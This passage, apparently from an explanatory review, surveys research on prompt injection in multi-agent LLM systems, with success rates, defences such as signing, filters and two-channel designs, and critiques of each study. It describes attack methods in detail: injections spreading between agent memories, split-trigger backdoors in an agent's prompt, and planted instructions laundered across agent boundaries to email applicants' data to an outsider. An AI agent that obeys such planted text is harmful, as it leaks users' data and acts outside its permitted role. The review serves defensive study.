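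Lee and Tiwari also simulated a town of up to 50 agents that met in random pairs and remembered their conversations. The injected text spread from one agent to all 50 in about 11 turns. The minimum would be six turns if each agent meets one other per turn, because the number infected can at most double each time. The spread depended on a trick that made the model responsible for rating each memory's importance give the injected text the highest score. Without the trick, the infection died out after about three turns.

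Labelling each message with the name of the agent that wrote it reduced the attack's success by only 5%. Combining the label with a special symbol that marked other agents' text stopped every attack. But Lee and Tiwari wrote those attacks by hand, and similar prompt defences later failed against adaptive attackers.

### Six agents and 14 routes

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) tested 14 attack routes into a system of six agents that analyses companies' financial filings. An orchestrator gives work to agents for retrieval, coding, analysis, compliance and output. They wrote 50 attack texts per route and counted an attack as successful when the targeted agent did something outside its permitted role. Attacks through tool outputs, such as retrieved documents, succeeded 43% of the time, and attacks through messages between agents succeeded 31% of the time.

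They then added four defences. Agents signed their messages cryptographically and attached a record of where the contents came from. Filters checked everything entering or leaving an agent. Access controls outside the models limited each agent to the tools for its role, and a monitor looked for unusual patterns of communication.

| Route | Prompt rules only | Signing | Filters | Limited tools | Monitor | All four |
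|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | 19% | 19% | 8.4% | 19% | 14% | 3.8% |
| Tool outputs | 43% | 43% | 9.5% | 34% | 38% | 4.6% |
| Messages between agents | 31% | 2.8% | 31% | 31% | 24% | 1.2% |
| Manipulating the orchestrator | 28% | 18% | 22% | 16% | 4.5% | 3.4% |

Paul and Nandy report that the four defences together cut the overall success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. The 4.2% doesn't match their table, whose four rows cover three, four, four and three routes. Weighted by those counts, the last column averages about 3.2%. The filters inspect every message between agents, yet attacks through those messages succeeded just as often with the filters as without them.

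The study can't show that six agents are easier to attack than one, because it didn't test a single agent on the same work. A document that hijacks the retrieval agent might also have hijacked one agent doing everything. The models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B) are from 2024. For each route, the researchers reported only the highest of the three models' success rates, which by itself inflates the results. If an attack had a 25% chance of working on every model, chance variation over 50 attempts on each would bring the highest rate to about 30% on average.

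It is also unclear whether the 31% for messages counts only cases where the attacker had already taken over one agent. If so, an attack entering through a document and then spreading would succeed about 13% of the time ($0.43\times0.31$). If the 31% covers the whole route, agents passed on about seven in ten of the injections that got in.

The researchers refined the attack texts against the prompt rules and then left them unchanged, so the last column is weak evidence of how the four defences would perform against an attacker who adapts to them. The filters also wrongly flag 2.3% of clean messages. If these errors are independent, a task with 15 messages between agents would have at least one false alarm about 30% of the time.

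### Does a signature help if the sender is deceived?

A signature shows which agent sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way. This stops an intruder from slipping a forged message into the pipeline. But in the purchasing example, the reader itself writes the sentence about the deposit and signs it with a valid key, so the signature gives the analyst, if anything, more reason to trust it.

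Paul and Nandy credit signing with the fall from 31% to 2.8%, arguing that injected instructions can't forge a signature. But in one of their routes, a compromised agent puts instructions into its own output, which it would sign like any other message. Perhaps the testers inserted hostile messages without valid signatures, in which case they measured protection against forgery.

The record of a message's origins could be more useful than the signature. Software could use the record to refuse any payment to an account number that came from a supplier's document, whichever agent passed the number on. That rule would protect the chain even if the agent that read the document was deceived, while signing would stop an intruder from altering the record.

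### One agent and several on the same task

In the tests on the Enron emails described earlier, GPT-4o executed the key-stealing script in 80% of runs when it worked in a group of agents and in 2% when it worked alone. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* suggests this happened because the agent that ran the code saw neither the planted email nor the user's request, so the script looked like ordinary work from another agent.

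With GPT-4o-mini, the same attack's success rate rose only from 22% to 36%. The researchers also adapted the attack text for the group and used a different agent framework, so the number of agents may not explain the whole difference.

In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) kept the tasks and the model fixed and changed only how the agents were organised. Their attacker was a user who openly asked for something harmful, so the tests measure misuse, not hidden injections. The table shows how often GPT-4o completed the harmful task.

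| Arrangement | Browser | Coding | Desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Orchestrator with one executor | 3–5% | 14.4–25% | 2.3–4.5% |
| Orchestrator with two to four specialists | 27–38% | 17.5–25.6% | 4.5–9.1% |

In the browser tests, a single agent refused 75% of the requests at the planning stage, while the systems with specialists refused 40% to 45%. The orchestrator had broken the requests into small steps, such as opening a page or filling in a form, and a specialist that sees only one step may not recognise the harm. An injection could exploit this loss of context. But an orchestrator with one executor did better in the browser tests than a single agent, so adding agents doesn't always make a system less safe.

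The desktop figures are weak evidence because there were only 44 harmful tasks and the agents could hardly do the harmless ones either. GPT-4o is also an old model, so newer models may not show the same increases.

An attack's success also depends on how the agents are connected. *MESA* (2026) corrupted one communication channel at a time. In a customer-service task, the attack succeeded about 35% of the time when the agents formed a chain and about 10% when they could all talk to one another. Each agent in that task held different facts, so a supervisor might have no other source for what the corrupted channel reported. In a debate, where all the agents had the same question, the attack succeeded about 7% of the time on average. A committee has this advantage over a pipeline provided that the attacker reaches only one member.

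In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026), the attacker was itself one of six agents that exchanged views for ten rounds. The attack succeeded 65% of the time when the attacker was at the centre of the network, 33% when all the agents were connected to one another, and 24% when the attacker was at the edge. The supermarket chain should therefore avoid giving the coordinator's job to the agent that reads quotations.

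### A group chat where the secret didn't spread

Injections don't always spread. In *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026) gave one agent in a group chat a secret and tried to extract it. Most attempts failed. In one run the agent revealed the secret, but the two other agents didn't repeat it.

Attacks succeeded more often in a second system, where a root agent passed requests to specialist agents. A direct attempt to get a secret key failed in all five trials, but repeating the request up to 15 times worked in three of five. A request for a private settings file succeeded in two of five trials, and in all five when the user added that the file was harmless.

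These results are weak evidence in either direction. The main tests used Llama 3 8B, a small, old model, and ran only three to five times each. Even with no successes in five runs, the true success rate could be as high as 45%. The researchers also typed their attacks as the user, so they didn't test whether hidden text in a document would spread.

Qiao and colleagues conclude that compromised agents could influence others, but the group chat provides little evidence for this. They found that a prompt that worked on one agent tended to work on the rest, which would also happen with copies of the same model that never exchanged messages.

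### Attacks in two harmless-looking parts

A filter between agents can also miss an attack because no single message contains all of it. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, put one part, a key phrase, in the user's request. They hid the other part in the standing instructions of one agent, such as an agent run by an outside company. An orchestrator splits the request into pieces and sends each piece to an agent. The attack takes effect only if the piece with the key reaches the altered agent:

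$$P(\text{success})=P(\text{key reaches the altered agent})\times P(\text{hidden text then works})$$

For example, the chain might use a freight company's agent to estimate delivery costs. If someone had altered that agent's instructions so that a certain product code triggered hidden behaviour, the packaging supplier would only need the clerk to include that code in a request. This works like a backdoor, except that the hidden behaviour is in the agent's prompt rather than the model's parameters.

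Arif and colleagues tested the attack on three small open models in three network layouts. At first it succeeded 23% to 33% of the time on average. This rose to 60% to 65% after a program chose where to place the two parts and how strongly the key affected routing. Guard models, which check each message separately, also detected far fewer of the improved attacks.

The attacker had several advantages. One agent was already compromised, and the program could adjust the simulated router directly, whereas a real attacker could probably influence routing only through the wording of a request. An attack counted as successful if the agent printed a special marker, which is much easier than making it steal data. In one layout, the hidden text produced the marker without the key in up to half of the runs, although the paper describes such false activations as close to zero.

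Some systems let a model pick an agent from a list of descriptions, so an attacker may be able to get a hostile agent chosen without altering an existing one. When Qiao and colleagues had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro choose an agent to book flights, the models picked the one with the more positive description about 98% of the time. A chain that approves its outside agents in advance doesn't have to rely on what their owners write about them.

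### When dividing the work protects

Dividing the work protects a system when the model that reads untrusted text cannot take actions itself and can pass on only restricted data, as in the map-reduce design described earlier. In the purchasing pipeline, software could restrict that model's output to a price, a delivery time of 1 to 60 days, and a yes or no for food certification. The last two fields allow only 120 combinations, and none of the three can hold an instruction about a deposit. Adding a field for "other remarks" would let instructions through again if a later model read it.

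Securing each agent separately isn't enough. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents that each used CaMeL, which keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans an agent's actions. A database agent fetched job applicants' details, an orchestrator had them summarised, and a notification agent was supposed to send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The researchers planted an instruction in the database to email the details to an outsider.

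The first two agents kept to their plans, but the orchestrator pasted the summary, including the planted instruction, into its request to the notification agent. That agent treats the orchestrator as its user, so its planning model read the instruction as part of a trusted request and added the email. The researchers call this "boundary laundering".

Their solution gives agents two separate channels. One carries instructions, and the other carries values that the receiving agent can use but its planning model never reads. The software rejects any instruction that depends on the output of a tool. The notification agent's planner would then learn only that it must send some content to some recipient, and ordinary code would fill in both.

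They tested this on AgentDojo's tasks, which they divided among specialised agents, with 949 attacked cases for each of five models.

| Model | No added defence | Each agent secured separately | Two channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

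When each agent had its own protection, about nine of 4,745 attacks got through, all using boundary laundering. None succeeded against GPT-5.5, but these were fixed attacks from a public benchmark, so it might not resist an adaptive attacker. The stronger argument for two channels is the design, which keeps untrusted text out of the instructions however an attacker words it. But the software has to track every dependency correctly, and the current version misses some indirect ones.

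Most of the performance loss came from securing the agents, which lowered the completion rate on a set of industrial maintenance tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average and by 13.4 for the two strongest models. Adding the second channel lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average and by less than one point for the two strongest. Most failures happened because an agent had committed to a plan before seeing the data. Sometimes an agent couldn't find figures for the requested dates and returned figures for other dates, which the next agent used without noticing.

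A delivery record that the packaging supplier made up could get through the second channel just as easily, so the chain would still need to check such figures against its own log.
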